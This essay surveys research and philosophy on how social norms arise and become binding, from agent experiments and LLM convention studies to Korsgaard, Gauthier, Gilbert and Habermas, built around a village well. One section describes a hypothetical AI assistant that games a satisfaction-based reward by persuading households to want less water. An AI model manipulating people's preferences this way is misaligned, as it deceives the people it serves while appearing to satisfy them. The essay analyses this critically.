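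Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, point out that the researchers, not the agents, wrote the rule that classed behaviour as approved or disapproved in the berry experiments. The agents learned to obey and enforce this rule, so their behaviour showed a regularity backed by sanctions. Nothing in the reported results suggests that they regarded eating the harmless berry as wrong, rather than just likely to be punished.

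### Learning what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues went further and let the agents work out what to disapprove of. Each agent can fire a beam that harms any other agent in range, and all the agents learn of every firing. If an agent could have fired but didn't, this counts as approval. From these records, each agent trains a private classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of what it sees another agent doing.

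Vinitsky and colleagues also gave the agents a motive to punish whatever the group disapproves of. Patterns of disapproval that arose by chance early in training then grew, because agents copied and added to them. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect. In two games where agents are tempted to leave the work to others, groups of these agents freeloaded less, coordinated better and earned more. The norms they settled on were not always the best available, which the researchers consider realistic.

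This comes closer to a social norm than the berry experiments do, since nobody told the agents which behaviour to punish. But the agents have a built-in motive to punish, which Anderson said self-interested people lack. Vinitsky and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people do have such a motive, which makes it a fair assumption about humans. The experiment shows how a group of conformist punishers arrives at a shared norm, but it doesn't explain where conformist punishers come from.

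Counting silence as approval is more questionable. In the village, many people who see a neighbour overdraw will say nothing because they want to avoid a quarrel. A learner that counts their silence as approval will infer that the village has no limit.

Predicting disapproval is also different from sharing it. Each agent's classifier predicts whether the group would disapprove of an action. If the group began to approve of overdrawing, the agents would follow as soon as their classifiers learned the change. A person who regards the limit as binding might instead tell the rest of the village that they were wrong.

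### Assuming that there are rules

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build agents that assume from the start that they live among people who share norms, most of whom follow them while pursuing their own desires. The agents don't know what the norms are, so they infer them from what others do.

The agents use Bayesian reasoning, revising their probabilities as evidence comes in. Suppose a newcomer to the village thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a 20-litre limit. She expects a household to stop at 20 litres 90% of the time if there is a limit, and 30% of the time if there isn't. Each household she sees stopping at 20 multiplies the odds of a limit by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Each one that draws more multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. If five households stop and one overdraws, the odds are 3⁵/7, or about 35 to 1,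 so she is still 97% sure that the limit exists despite the violation.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments, groups of such agents converge on shared norms even if they begin with different beliefs about them. New arrivals then learn the norms quickly, since nearly everyone follows them. A mistaken belief in a norm can therefore help create it. If an agent wrongly thinks there is a limit and keeps to it, others take its restraint as evidence of the limit and keep to it too, so it soon becomes a shared norm.

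This result depends heavily on the agents' assumption that norms exist. If the villagers drew 20 litres only because their buckets held no more, an agent that expects to find rules might mistake this for a rule. The agents represent obligations and prohibitions, which fruit flies presumably don't, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them those categories. The result helps explain how a group that already thinks in terms of obligation could come to agree on what it is obliged to do.

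### Language models that agree on a name

Agents built from language models already contain a great deal of human culture. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 such agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random each pick a letter from a list of ten. The prompt describes a reward of points if the letters match and a penalty if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions but isn't told that there are other players.

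In every group, all the agents ended up using the same letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups also developed biases that their members didn't start with. Two of the models showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move, yet some letters were much more likely than others to become the group's choice. A simpler game with two letters, M and Q, shows how this happens. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But by the third move, agents with one particular history of mismatches chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up as agents respond to one another.

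In the final experiment, the researchers waited for a group to agree on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. The number required depended on which letter the group had agreed on.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents created anything. They showed the game's rules to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most recognised a coordination game and said the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, also predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing research findings from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg add that the experimenters' code narrows an agent's options to the matching word after a success,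 which makes repetition trivial.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues say that this rule is a standard part of the naming game and doesn't guarantee agreement across a group. Different pairs match on different letters, so agents who stuck with their first success would prevent a consensus. When the researchers asked the models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. An agent that doesn't know it belongs to a population can hardly be acting out what it has read about populations. An agent reciting a known result also wouldn't abandon an established letter because of a stubborn minority, or for no outside reason, as groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes did.

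The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour but less convincing about the individual agents, which may well have learned from human writing that one should repeat what works. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this but consider it harmless, since the prompt encourages that strategy anyway.

The dispute has limited bearing on the origin of moral norms, because even on the most generous reading the agents formed only a convention. Each agent aims to match its partner, and no letter is better than another. The result fits Millikan's definition of a convention better than Lewis's, which it doesn't quite meet because agents who think they have a single partner can't have common knowledge of what the whole group does. No agent reproaches another for picking the wrong letter. The agents changed one another's choices but not one another's goals, because the prompt told each of them throughout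 the game to collect points.

### A newcomer among strangers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current language models can pick up a norm they have never encountered. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place and has to do something simple, such as order at the counter and leave. Five to nine other agents are there, all following scripts. Each place has a hidden, deliberately arbitrary rule, such as a zigzag queue or a door that only one group may use. Any agent that breaks the rule gets a red X that everyone can see, and the newcomer loses reward each time it gets one.

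There are 50 such norms. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn each one, and the researchers then test the newcomer in the same place and in an unfamiliar one. It succeeds only if it finishes its task without a single violation.

| Newcomer | Success in the familiar place | Success in an unfamiliar place | Task completion in the familiar place, ignoring violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
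| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly follows the norm when told what it is, so the models' main difficulty is finding that out. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because it takes the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty participants each played two norms from a set of 25.

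Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell a norm from a habit. For each of the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they made all the scripted agents also perform an irrelevant action that no one was punished for omitting. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It used the sanctions to identify which shared behavior was required.

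The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched other agents ignore this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalised with a red X itself. Training helped a little. A small model that had never succeeded before training reached a 13.7% success rate on new norms after practising how to act and how to judge others, but it still learned almost nothing from watching.

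This casts some doubt on Leibo and colleagues' conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms. They expect newcomers to learn largely from sanctions aimed at other people, and they model people as language models. Actual language models are poor at this kind of learning, while most of the human participants said they relied at least partly on watching others. Either people do something beyond pattern completion, or today's models complete patterns less well than people do.

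The other agents in *NormGym* follow scripts, so newcomers can learn the norm but can't influence it. The test therefore has no bearing on how norms begin. A model that avoids the red X complies to avoid a penalty, like a driver who slows down for speed cameras.

### Preferences that the norm produced

Suppose the despised family has been barred from the well for three generations. Its members walk to a muddy stream, and they have heard all their lives that this is their place. They choose the ban when asked which rule they prefer. Philosophers call this an "adaptive preference", meaning one that people have adjusted to what they can get. All 100 households then prefer the ban to open access, so any aggregation method that respects unanimity has to rank the ban higher.

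This result is unsurprising if Leibo and colleagues are right that people generally come to regard the common practices of their society as right and proper. The ban helped produce the family's preference, so the preference can't be independent evidence that the ban is acceptable. The same is true of the preferences of the other 99 households, who grew up with the ban too.

Ignoring every preference that a norm produced would throw out far too much. Villagers who find overdrawing shameful also learned this from their neighbours. If most of what people want comes from society, a preference's social origin is no reason to accept or reject it.

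The strength of people's feelings about a rule doesn't help much in telling whether it prevents harm. Li and colleagues remark that people punish breaches of silly rules just as seriously as breaches of rules that prevent real harm. Someone who grew up with taboos on both a poisonous berry and a harmless one may feel the same disgust at each. A reward model trained on her comparisons would give both berries low scores, and nobody could tell from those scores which taboo protects people. Developers have the same problem, since they grew up with taboos of their own.

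A more careful developer would ask what the barred family would want if it had grown up with access to the well. That seems fairer, and it would probably give a different answer. But she could equally ask what the other households would want if they had grown up by the stream, or what everyone would want if they had grown up in another village. To choose among these questions, she needs a view about which upbringing gives people a proper sense of what they are owed. Someone who had lived under both rules could at least compare them, though each rule would have influenced that person too.

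### A learner that changes what people want

An AI system that talks to people can affect their preferences as well as learn from them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this difficult problem.

Suppose the village gets an AI assistant and rewards it based on the amount of water each household receives divided by the amount it wants. Every household wants 30 litres and gets 20, so the assistant scores 67%. It could raise the score by finding another spring, which is hard. Or it could score 100% without supplying any more water, by persuading everyone that 20 litres is plenty.

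The households now have everything they want, but they are no better off by the standard of what they wanted before, so whether this is an improvement depends on which preferences count. Arrow avoided this difficulty by assuming that the method of choosing doesn't affect people's values.

Neither choice works as a general policy. If the assistant must always serve people's original preferences, it will treat every change of mind as a loss, even when a household changes its mind because it now understands why the well runs dry. If the assistant serves whatever people end up wanting, it has a reason to make them want things that are easy to supply. It would also be rewarded for persuading the barred family to be content with the stream.

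An AI system can learn to change people's preferences without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a system on how satisfied people are over months of use, training will favour whatever raises satisfaction, and changing people's tastes may be easier than catering to them. The danger is smaller when a developer fits a reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons. But if the raters who supply the next set have used the system for a year, some of their preferences may come from it.

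A widely used assistant could also shift conventions. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite experiments on people in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a group's convention. An assistant that gives all 100 households the same advice every day is at least as consistent as those minorities. But the experiments involved arbitrary conventions, and people might be much less willing to give up norms they care about.

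Asking people afterwards whether they are glad to have changed doesn't solve the problem. A household that has come to want only 20 litres will probably say yes, whether the assistant gave it good reasons or wore it down.

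## What makes a norm binding on someone who would rather break it?

Suppose a villager called Joan finds an old pipe in her cellar that runs into the well. She could draw ten extra litres every night without the other households ever knowing, so sanctions give her no reason to hold back. She grew up thinking overdrawing is shameful, and the pipe makes her uneasy. But she knows her upbringing gave her this feeling, and she wonders whether the feeling is a good reason to leave the water alone.

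In *The Sources of Normativity*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992) calls this "the normative question". She is asking what justifies the claims that morality makes on people, not how they came to believe in those claims. Her example is Bernard Mandeville's ironic description of virtue as something politicians invented to keep people in line. Korsgaard accepts that this could reasonably explain how moral practices began, but she thinks nobody who believed it would stay committed to them.

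### The gap between "is" and "ought"

One quick response to Joan is that no facts could answer her question, because statements about how things are do not logically entail a statement about how they ought to be. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap and usually credit it to Hume. Joan can accept that every household prefers the limit to a dry well, and that her extra ten litres would leave the others with slightly less, and still deny without contradiction that she ought to leave the pipe alone. The argument becomes valid if we add that people ought to do their part in whatever everyone prefers, but that premise already contains an "ought", as Lewis's argument about conventions did. Nobody can deduce that a norm is valid from preferences alone, however many are listed.

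Preferences can explain why people accept a norm, even though we can't deduce from them that the norm is valid. Joan's belief that overdrawing is wrong is itself a fact, and other facts, such as her parents' scolding, can explain it.

Appeals to agreement or divine command face the same gap as appeals to preferences. "The villagers agreed to the limit" doesn't entail that Joan ought to keep to it, and neither does "God commands it". Korsgaard points out that concepts such as knowledge are also normative, because they guide what we should think. If the gap discredited every "ought", it would discredit the claim that people ought to believe what the evidence supports.

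Still, learning why we accept a norm can change whether we keep accepting it. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later, valid will that she could easily suppress. It leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend the money on beer and comic books.

She would hate herself for doing so, but reading Hume has led her to believe that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally damage a system of rules that everyone relies on. This act would stay secret, damage nothing and help pay for research, so her disapproval now seems to her poorly grounded. It might still be strong enough to stop her, but she would cure herself of it if she could.

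Joan's ten litres also do very little harm, so the same explanation might persuade her to get over her shame. To show that it shouldn't, someone would have to give her a reason to keep to the limit even once she knows where her feelings came from.

### Agreements that pay

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier takes Joan's preferences as given and tries to show that keeping fair agreements serves them. He asks what kind of person it would benefit her to be. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) describes the two kinds he compares. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if doing so brings her the best result. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair agreement whenever she expects this to leave her better off than if nobody cooperated, even if cheating would bring her more.

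In East and West's well game, each neighbour gets 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both overdraw. If only one overdraws, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. A constrained maximiser keeps to the limit if she thinks her partner is more than one-third likely to do the same, because she then expects more than the 1 she would get if both overdrew.

Gauthier measures fairness by what each side gives up. He takes the largest gain each could get without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement, and asks what share of it each concedes. The fairest bargain makes the biggest concession as small as possible. When both neighbours keep to the limit, each concedes 40%. If East overdraws every second day, West concedes 85% and East only 10%. Repeated games could sustain either arrangement, but mutual restraint is fairer by Gauthier's test.

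Nobody will see Joan use the pipe, but her neighbours may be able to tell what kind of person she is. If they could always tell, a straightforward maximiser would get 1 from everyone, while a constrained maximiser would get 3 from her own kind and 1 from the rest, so she could never do worse. Gauthier calls people "translucent" because others can only partly detect their dispositions.

To see how much detection his argument needs, let *r* be the share of villagers who are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and loses out. In every other case both overdraw. The average results are

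constrained: 1 + 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*)

straightforward: 1 + 4*qr*

Being constrained pays better when

*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/(2*r*)

If half the villagers are constrained maximisers, constraint does better on average only when they are more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. For example, if they recognise each other 80% of the time (*p*) and are fooled 20% of the time (*q*), a constrained maximiser averages 1.7 and a straightforward one 1.4. If only a tenth of the villagers are constrained, the ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 6.5.

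People do reveal their intentions to some extent. Capraro and Halpern (2016) note that deception is accompanied by physical signs such as wider pupils, and they explain cooperation with the idea that players are partly transparent. But some people are good liars. If Joan could fool constrained maximisers 40% of the time while other cheats managed only 20%, she would average 1.8 as a cheat and 1.7 as an honest person, so Gauthier's argument would give her no reason to be honest.

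Even if her neighbours can read her easily, Joan can wait until they have judged her trustworthy and then go down to the cellar. By then, she gains more by taking the water than by leaving it. Gauthier replies that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. This view is coherent, but Joan has no obvious reason to accept it if her only standard is getting what she wants. Gauthier may have shown that she would have been wise to become someone who never thinks about the pipe, but Joan is already thinking about it when she decides whether to take the water.

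Two constrained maximisers may also fail to cooperate with each other. Mintoff points out that if each will cooperate only if she expects the other to, both may wait. Defining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with other constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggests that each should instead look for someone who would return cooperation after seeing her cooperate first.

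Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If so, the village must already contain people who keep agreements before Joan has any reason to become one of them.

If these problems could be solved, Gauthier would have shown that the limit is valid in one sense, as good advice for Joan, but not why her neighbours think she owes them her restraint. Anderson objects that the reasons rational choice theory gives people to conform to a norm are incidental to why they approve of it, and this seems a fair objection here too.

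Choice data could show part of what Gauthier describes. A straightforward maximiser and a constrained maximiser may both keep to the limit on drawing water while they expect to go on sharing a well. On the last day before one of them moves away, only the constrained maximiser of the two still does. But a neighbour who enjoys being fair would also keep to the limit that day, so a developer still couldn't tell why a villager had kept to it.

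### What "wrong" expresses

On the account the American philosopher Allan Gibbard gives in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), if Joan said that using the pipe was wrong, she would be expressing her acceptance of norms. Sinnott-Armstrong's *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* identifies this as the book's central claim. Joan would not be describing the pipe or reporting what the village thinks. For moral words, the norms are about feelings. To call an act wrong is to accept norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with that person.

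If Gibbard is right, the is-ought gap exists because people use "ought" statements for something other than describing, so descriptions don't entail them.

Gibbard's explanation of why people can accept norms is that doing so helps them coordinate. The villagers can talk about secret pipes before anyone finds one. If they come to agree about what to do and whom to blame, and the agreement moves them when they have to act, they can rely on one another. Natural selection could have favoured people with this ability. This explanation needs no moral facts, and it accounts for the effort people put into arguing about norms, which would be strange if they differed only in taste.

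This is a better account of acceptance than Gauthier's, partly because it doesn't turn acceptance into another preference. Joan can accept the limit and still want the water more than she wants to keep to it. Gibbard also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. A villager might decide on reflection that the barred family should have water, but go along with the ban because she can't bring herself to make a scene. Anyone who recorded only her choices would conclude that she accepted the ban. What she says in an open discussion would be better evidence of which norms she accepts.

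One worry is that Joan could simply stop accepting the norm. In *Normativity*, Parfit raises a similar worry about R. M. Hare, an earlier Oxford philosopher. Parfit says that when people like Hare call something important, they are expressing their concern rather than claiming that it really matters. Hare didn't think he was denying anything, because he thought no other account of what "really matters" means made sense.

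An expressivist can add that if Joan accepts that overdrawing is wrong whether or not anyone thinks so, she will condemn it even in a future version of herself who has stopped caring. This explains well why moral norms seem independent of what people want, but it doesn't explain what binds a Joan who has already given up the norm. Her neighbours can say that she is wrong, and on Gibbard's account they would be expressing their own norms and trying to persuade her to accept them.

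Joan might also agree that guilt would make sense and still take the water. In *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, Nye considers whether people have good reasons to do what morality requires. Gibbard's definition leaves this question open, because norms for guilt and anger differ from norms for action. His theory explains what it is to think a norm valid, but it doesn't give Joan a test of validity independent of the norms people accept.

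### A law to oneself

Korsgaard begins with a view that Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf held in the seventeenth century, that obligation requires a lawgiver who can impose sanctions. They did not think people should obey out of fear. Korsgaard compares their view to a philosophy department that requires its students to take logic. A student may see why logic is useful, or may worry about losing her degree, but she can also take the course simply because it is required. The department can give any student excellent reasons to study logic, but it can require the course only of its own students, because they are the ones it can refuse a degree.

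This view leads to a regress, because Joan can ask why she should obey the lawgiver. Korsgaard answers that Joan is her own lawgiver. Korsgaard says other animals act on their desires without examining them, while a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Joan wants the water, but once she asks this, wanting it no longer settles what she will do. She needs a principle for deciding which desires to act on, and that principle expresses how she thinks of herself.

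Korsgaard defines a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself". Joan might think of herself as a mother, a Christian or a villager. Her obligations come from what these identities forbid. That is why people say things like "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

So far, the argument doesn't show that Joan should leave the pipe alone. If she thinks of herself only as the steward of her own interests, she will endorse her wish for more water. Korsgaard accepts this but adds that Joan needs some practical identity, because without one she would have no reasons to act. This need comes from being human, whatever else she is. If she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she has to value the humanity that makes her need them.

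Critics reply that this only commits Joan to valuing her own humanity. By the same reasoning, a neighbour must value his, but she can admit that he has his reasons and go on acting on hers. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't get Joan from valuing her own humanity to valuing his. She argues instead that reasons are not private, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. A word has a meaning only if people can use it wrongly. If "S" meant a sensation that only Joan could ever identify, then whatever she called "S" would be "S", and she could never use the word wrongly. Korsgaard thinks reasons must likewise be something that people can get wrong and can share.

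Korsgaard adds that people find it hard to ignore one another. If somebody calls Joan's name in the street, she can walk on, but it will take effort, and she will probably call back an excuse. An egoist can say that this only shows how easily people give in to pressure. Korsgaard answers with an argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. If you see yourself as one person among others, you have to admit that you have the same obligation.

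The barred family could use this argument. It has nothing to bargain with and no agreement to appeal to, but it can ask the other households at the well how they would like it. The households could still answer that they understand the question and don't care. Korsgaard thinks that hearing the words as words already means acknowledging the speaker as someone. That seems true, but acknowledging someone is not obviously the same as treating their reasons as your own.

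The philosopher G. A. Cohen objects to the link between obligation and identity. In a passage that Downing quotes on a philosophy blog, Cohen writes that he could give nothing to distant people who are dying and still be himself, though he "wouldn't feel very good" about himself. Korsgaard could reply that people often break their own laws without denying that those laws have authority, and that they punish themselves with guilt. But Cohen's objection is especially strong in Joan's case, because she could probably take an extra ten litres and still live with herself, even if she might not be able to after letting a stranger die of thirst.

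In Korsgaard's theory, Joan has to decide whether a desire gives her a reason to act, so her preferences aren't taken as given. This resembles Sen's idea that people rank their own preference rankings. The theory addresses acceptance and validity together, because it tries to show that what Joan must accept in order to act at all is also what she ought to do. It doesn't deduce this from facts about what she wants, so it isn't immediately open to the is-ought objection. A sceptic can still reply that a belief people need in order to act may be false.

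Choice data would be of little use for finding a practical identity, because it gives a reward model only what an outsider can observe. Korsgaard notes that to an outsider, a person's strongest desire may always seem to win, while the person making the choice seems to herself to be something over and above her desires that decides between them.

### Commitments made together

In *On Social Facts* (1989), Gilbert traces the obligation to what people have undertaken with one another. Suppose that when the drought began, every household at a village meeting openly showed that it was ready to join the others in keeping to 20 litres, and everybody knew this. On Gilbert's account, the households are now jointly committed to the limit. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) holds that people who act together have obligations to one another, and that each needs the agreement of the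 rest to leave early. Joan could abandon a personal resolution to drink less whenever she liked, but she can't cancel the joint limit by herself.

Gilbert's account explains well why Joan's neighbours would feel wronged if they found the pipe, and not just annoyed at having less water. In *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015), she argues that many central social phenomena involve a particular kind of right. Here, each household has a right to the others' restraint, so it can demand that restraint as its due and rebuke anyone who breaks the limit.

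None of this depends on what Joan prefers. Gilbert allows that a group can be jointly committed to a view that none of its members personally holds. The Borda count ranked the rationing rules B, A, C, although no household did. If the villagers had openly committed themselves to abide by the count, they would still owe it to one another to follow B.

In *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, Tossut objects to the idea that a joint commitment replaces people's own preferences, because then nobody could ever have a rational and fair reason to defect from it. Gilbert has suggested bringing personal preferences back in, but Tossut doubts that this can be done consistently.

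It is also unclear who has joined. Joan may have been a baby when the villagers adopted the limit. Gilbert thinks people can join without saying so, by openly taking part, and she extends the idea to whole countries. According to Lefkowitz's review of her 2006 book, *A Theory of Political Obligation*, she argues that, on plausible meanings of the words, to be a member of a political society is to have an obligation to support its institutions.

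Deriving an obligation from the fact of membership doesn't cross the is-ought gap if "member" already means someone with obligations. In that case, we can't establish that Joan is a member just by observing that she lives in the village and draws water at the usual hour.

A more serious objection is that people can jointly commit to something terrible. If the 99 other households openly commit to barring the despised family, each seems to owe it to the others to keep the family out. Gilbert accepts that such commitments create obligations, but she doesn't regard these as moral, and other considerations can outweigh them. This reply is sensible, but it means that a joint commitment can't show that a norm is valid. It explains how people become answerable to one another for keeping the norm.

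Preference data would miss joint commitments almost entirely. In two villages, every household might draw 20 litres of water and give the same answers to a developer's questions. The households in one village agreed to that limit together, while those in the other each decided privately that 20 litres was enough. Training a reward model on data from either village would give the same result, but only in the first would a household that started drawing 30 litres be breaking a commitment to its neighbours. To tell the villages apart, the developer would need to know what the households had said to one another.

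Nobody asked the barred family to join the households' commitment. Joan may owe her restraint to the 98 other households, but their commitment gives the family no claim to the water. Habermas, by contrast, would not count a rule as valid unless the family could accept it too.

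## Can argument among those affected make a norm valid?

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) and his colleague Karl-Otto Apel held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in open argument, a view known as discourse ethics. The 99 households that bar one family from the well agreed on the ban among themselves and have never had to defend it to that family.

### Influencing people and convincing them

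Suppose East wants West to draw less water. East could offer firewood, threaten to overdraw, or lie about how fast the well refills. Habermas calls this strategic action, because East does whatever it expects will change West's behavior. East could instead tell West that the well is dropping and that West has taken more than its share, and give reasons if West disagrees. Habermas calls this communicative action, in which people coordinate by agreeing on claims that each of them is free to reject. In the repeated games, East and West acted only strategically.

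Habermas thought that every speaker makes three claims at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. A villager would be making all three by saying to a neighbour at the well, "You've had your 20 litres, so please stop."

- Truth: the neighbour has in fact drawn 20 litres.
- Rightness: the limit is legitimate, and the villager may hold her to it.
- Sincerity: the villager means what he says, and isn't just trying to get to the bucket first.

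The neighbour can reject any of these claims. By speaking, the villager implicitly guarantees that he could back them up with reasons. If the neighbour accepts the claim of rightness, she accepts a reason for acting, and Habermas thinks this commits her to acting accordingly.

Critics point out that Habermas never shows that there are exactly three claims, and Dorschel notes that people also object to how loudly someone speaks. Critics also say Habermas tends to describe strategic actors as selfish, which rational choice theory doesn't require. Habermas argues that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones, since East's lie works only if West takes it for honest information, but most commentators think he failed to prove this in general.

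The distinction still helps explain norms. A threat gives West a reason to hold back only while East can carry it out, but a reason West has accepted still applies when East is away.

### The rules of argument

If the neighbour at the well says no, she and the villager can fall back on threats or they can argue. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for argument that aims to convince everyone taking part. He thinks people who argue seriously have to be consistent, say what they believe, and defend it when asked. He adds some rules, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Alexy, that protect the argument from power:

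1. Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any claim, make any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may stop anyone from using these rights.

Under these rules, only the "unforced force of the better argument" should move people. A village meeting breaks the first rule if it shuts out the barred family, and the third if tenants don't dare to contradict their landlord.

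### The two principles

Habermas states his view in two principles, (D) and (U). According to the 1983 version of (D), the discourse principle, people can claim that a norm is valid only if all those affected approve of it, or could approve of it, as participants in a practical discourse. A practical discourse is an argument about what people should do.

Participants in the argument have to test a norm against the universalization principle, (U). A norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects likely to follow for each person's interests if people generally followed the norm, and prefers those consequences to those of the known alternatives.

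"General observance" means that people consider what would happen if everyone followed the norm. Joan could not defend her secret pipe by pointing out that her ten litres make no difference. She would have to defend a rule that lets anyone with a hidden pipe use it, and the households without pipes could object to that rule.

In the 1990s Habermas widened (D) to cover legal norms as well as moral ones. He also revised (U) to take account of people's values, not only their interests, and to require that all concerned could accept the norm freely and jointly. Finally, he changed "only if" in (U) to "if and only if", so that passing the test was both necessary and sufficient for a norm to be valid.

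### A vote, a bargain and an argument

The village's three rationing rules are equal shares per household (A), equal shares per person (B), and shares that also count goats (C). Suppose the 55 small households have two members each and the 45 large ones have five. The last row of the table shows a mixed rule that nobody had proposed before the vote.

| Rule | Small household | Large household | Each person in a small household | Each person in a large household |
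|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same for each household | 20 litres | 20 litres | 10 litres | 4 litres |
| B: same for each person | 12 litres | 30 litres | 6 litres | 6 litres |
| Mixed: 5 litres per household, the rest per person | 14 litres | 27 litres | 7 litres | 5.5 litres |

If we apply (U) to the households' original rankings, no rule passes, because for each rule some households prefer a different one. With fixed preferences, (U) is just a voting rule that gives everyone a veto. Habermas therefore needs argument among those affected to change what they are willing to accept.

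A large household might point out that its children get four litres each under A, while people next door get ten. A small household might reply that scrubbing a floor takes as much water for two people as for five. Someone could then suggest the mixed rule. Every household would still like more water, but each may accept this rule because it answers objections the household couldn't dismiss.

The villagers might not reach this result, and Habermas would object to a philosopher announcing it for them. He criticised the American political philosopher John Rawls for designing the norms of a good society "on the drafting table".

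A vote on A, B and C could not have produced the mixed rule, and voters would not have had to give one another reasons. But in his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), Apel treats a majority decision that follows public debate as an approximation of what everyone would agree to. He considers this a better approximation than the guess of an enlightened ruler or an elite.

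Bargains are a harder case for Apel, because everyone who makes a bargain has agreed to it. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe thought that norms need no justification beyond legal procedures or negotiated deals, such as the whaling quotas that states agree on. Apel replies that a self-interested party has a reason to make a deal and also a reason to break it when nobody is looking, as Joan does. He adds that offers and threats help to set the terms of a bargain. If the large households owned the only rope, they could get more water without giving any better reasons.

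His most telling point is that a bargain can be rational for its parties yet unacceptable to outsiders. Rival mafia gangs, for example, can rationally agree to leave each other's drug trade alone. Similarly, the 99 households at the well can agree to keep the family out and divide its 20 litres, gaining a fifth of a litre each. This succeeds as a bargain but fails (U) if the family cannot accept it, because (U) covers everyone affected, including people outside the deal.

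### Why Joan is supposed to accept the principle

Joan can ask why she should care about (U). Apel answers that she already relies on the ethics behind it whenever she argues. He builds on the idea of a performative contradiction, in which the act of making a statement conflicts with its content. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sincerely assert them together, because asserting that it is raining presents it as something you believe.

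Apel applies this to ethics. Suppose Joan asserts as true that she need not recognise other people as having equal rights in an argument. By calling this true, she claims that it would stand up to anyone's objections, yet she also denies that everyone is entitled to object. Apel concludes that nobody can dispute the equal standing of arguers without relying on it.

The philosopher Hans Albert argued that any attempt to prove a first principle ends in an infinite regress, a circle or a dogma. Apel admits that a proof of his principle would be circular. He takes this circularity as evidence that the principle is inescapable, since even someone who attacks it has to use it.

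Habermas was more cautious. He thought that performative contradictions help people discover the rules of argument but don't justify those rules, and that no moral norm follows from the rules directly. In 1983 he tried to derive (U) from the rules together with an idea of what it means to justify a norm. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who argues seriously presupposes that all may speak, question claims and express their needs without coercion.
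2. To justify a norm is to show that the people it governs have good reason to adopt it.
3. If a norm damages someone's interests and she sees no good reason for it, she will object, and the others may not silence her.
4. A norm can therefore win everyone's agreement only if all can freely accept its consequences for everyone's interests.

The argument is weak where it moves to the last step. The rules give the barred family a right to be heard, but they don't oblige the others to give its thirst the same weight as their own. The 99 households could let the family speak, answer politely and still refuse it water. A duty to treat people as equals during an argument is also different from a duty to share a well with them afterwards.

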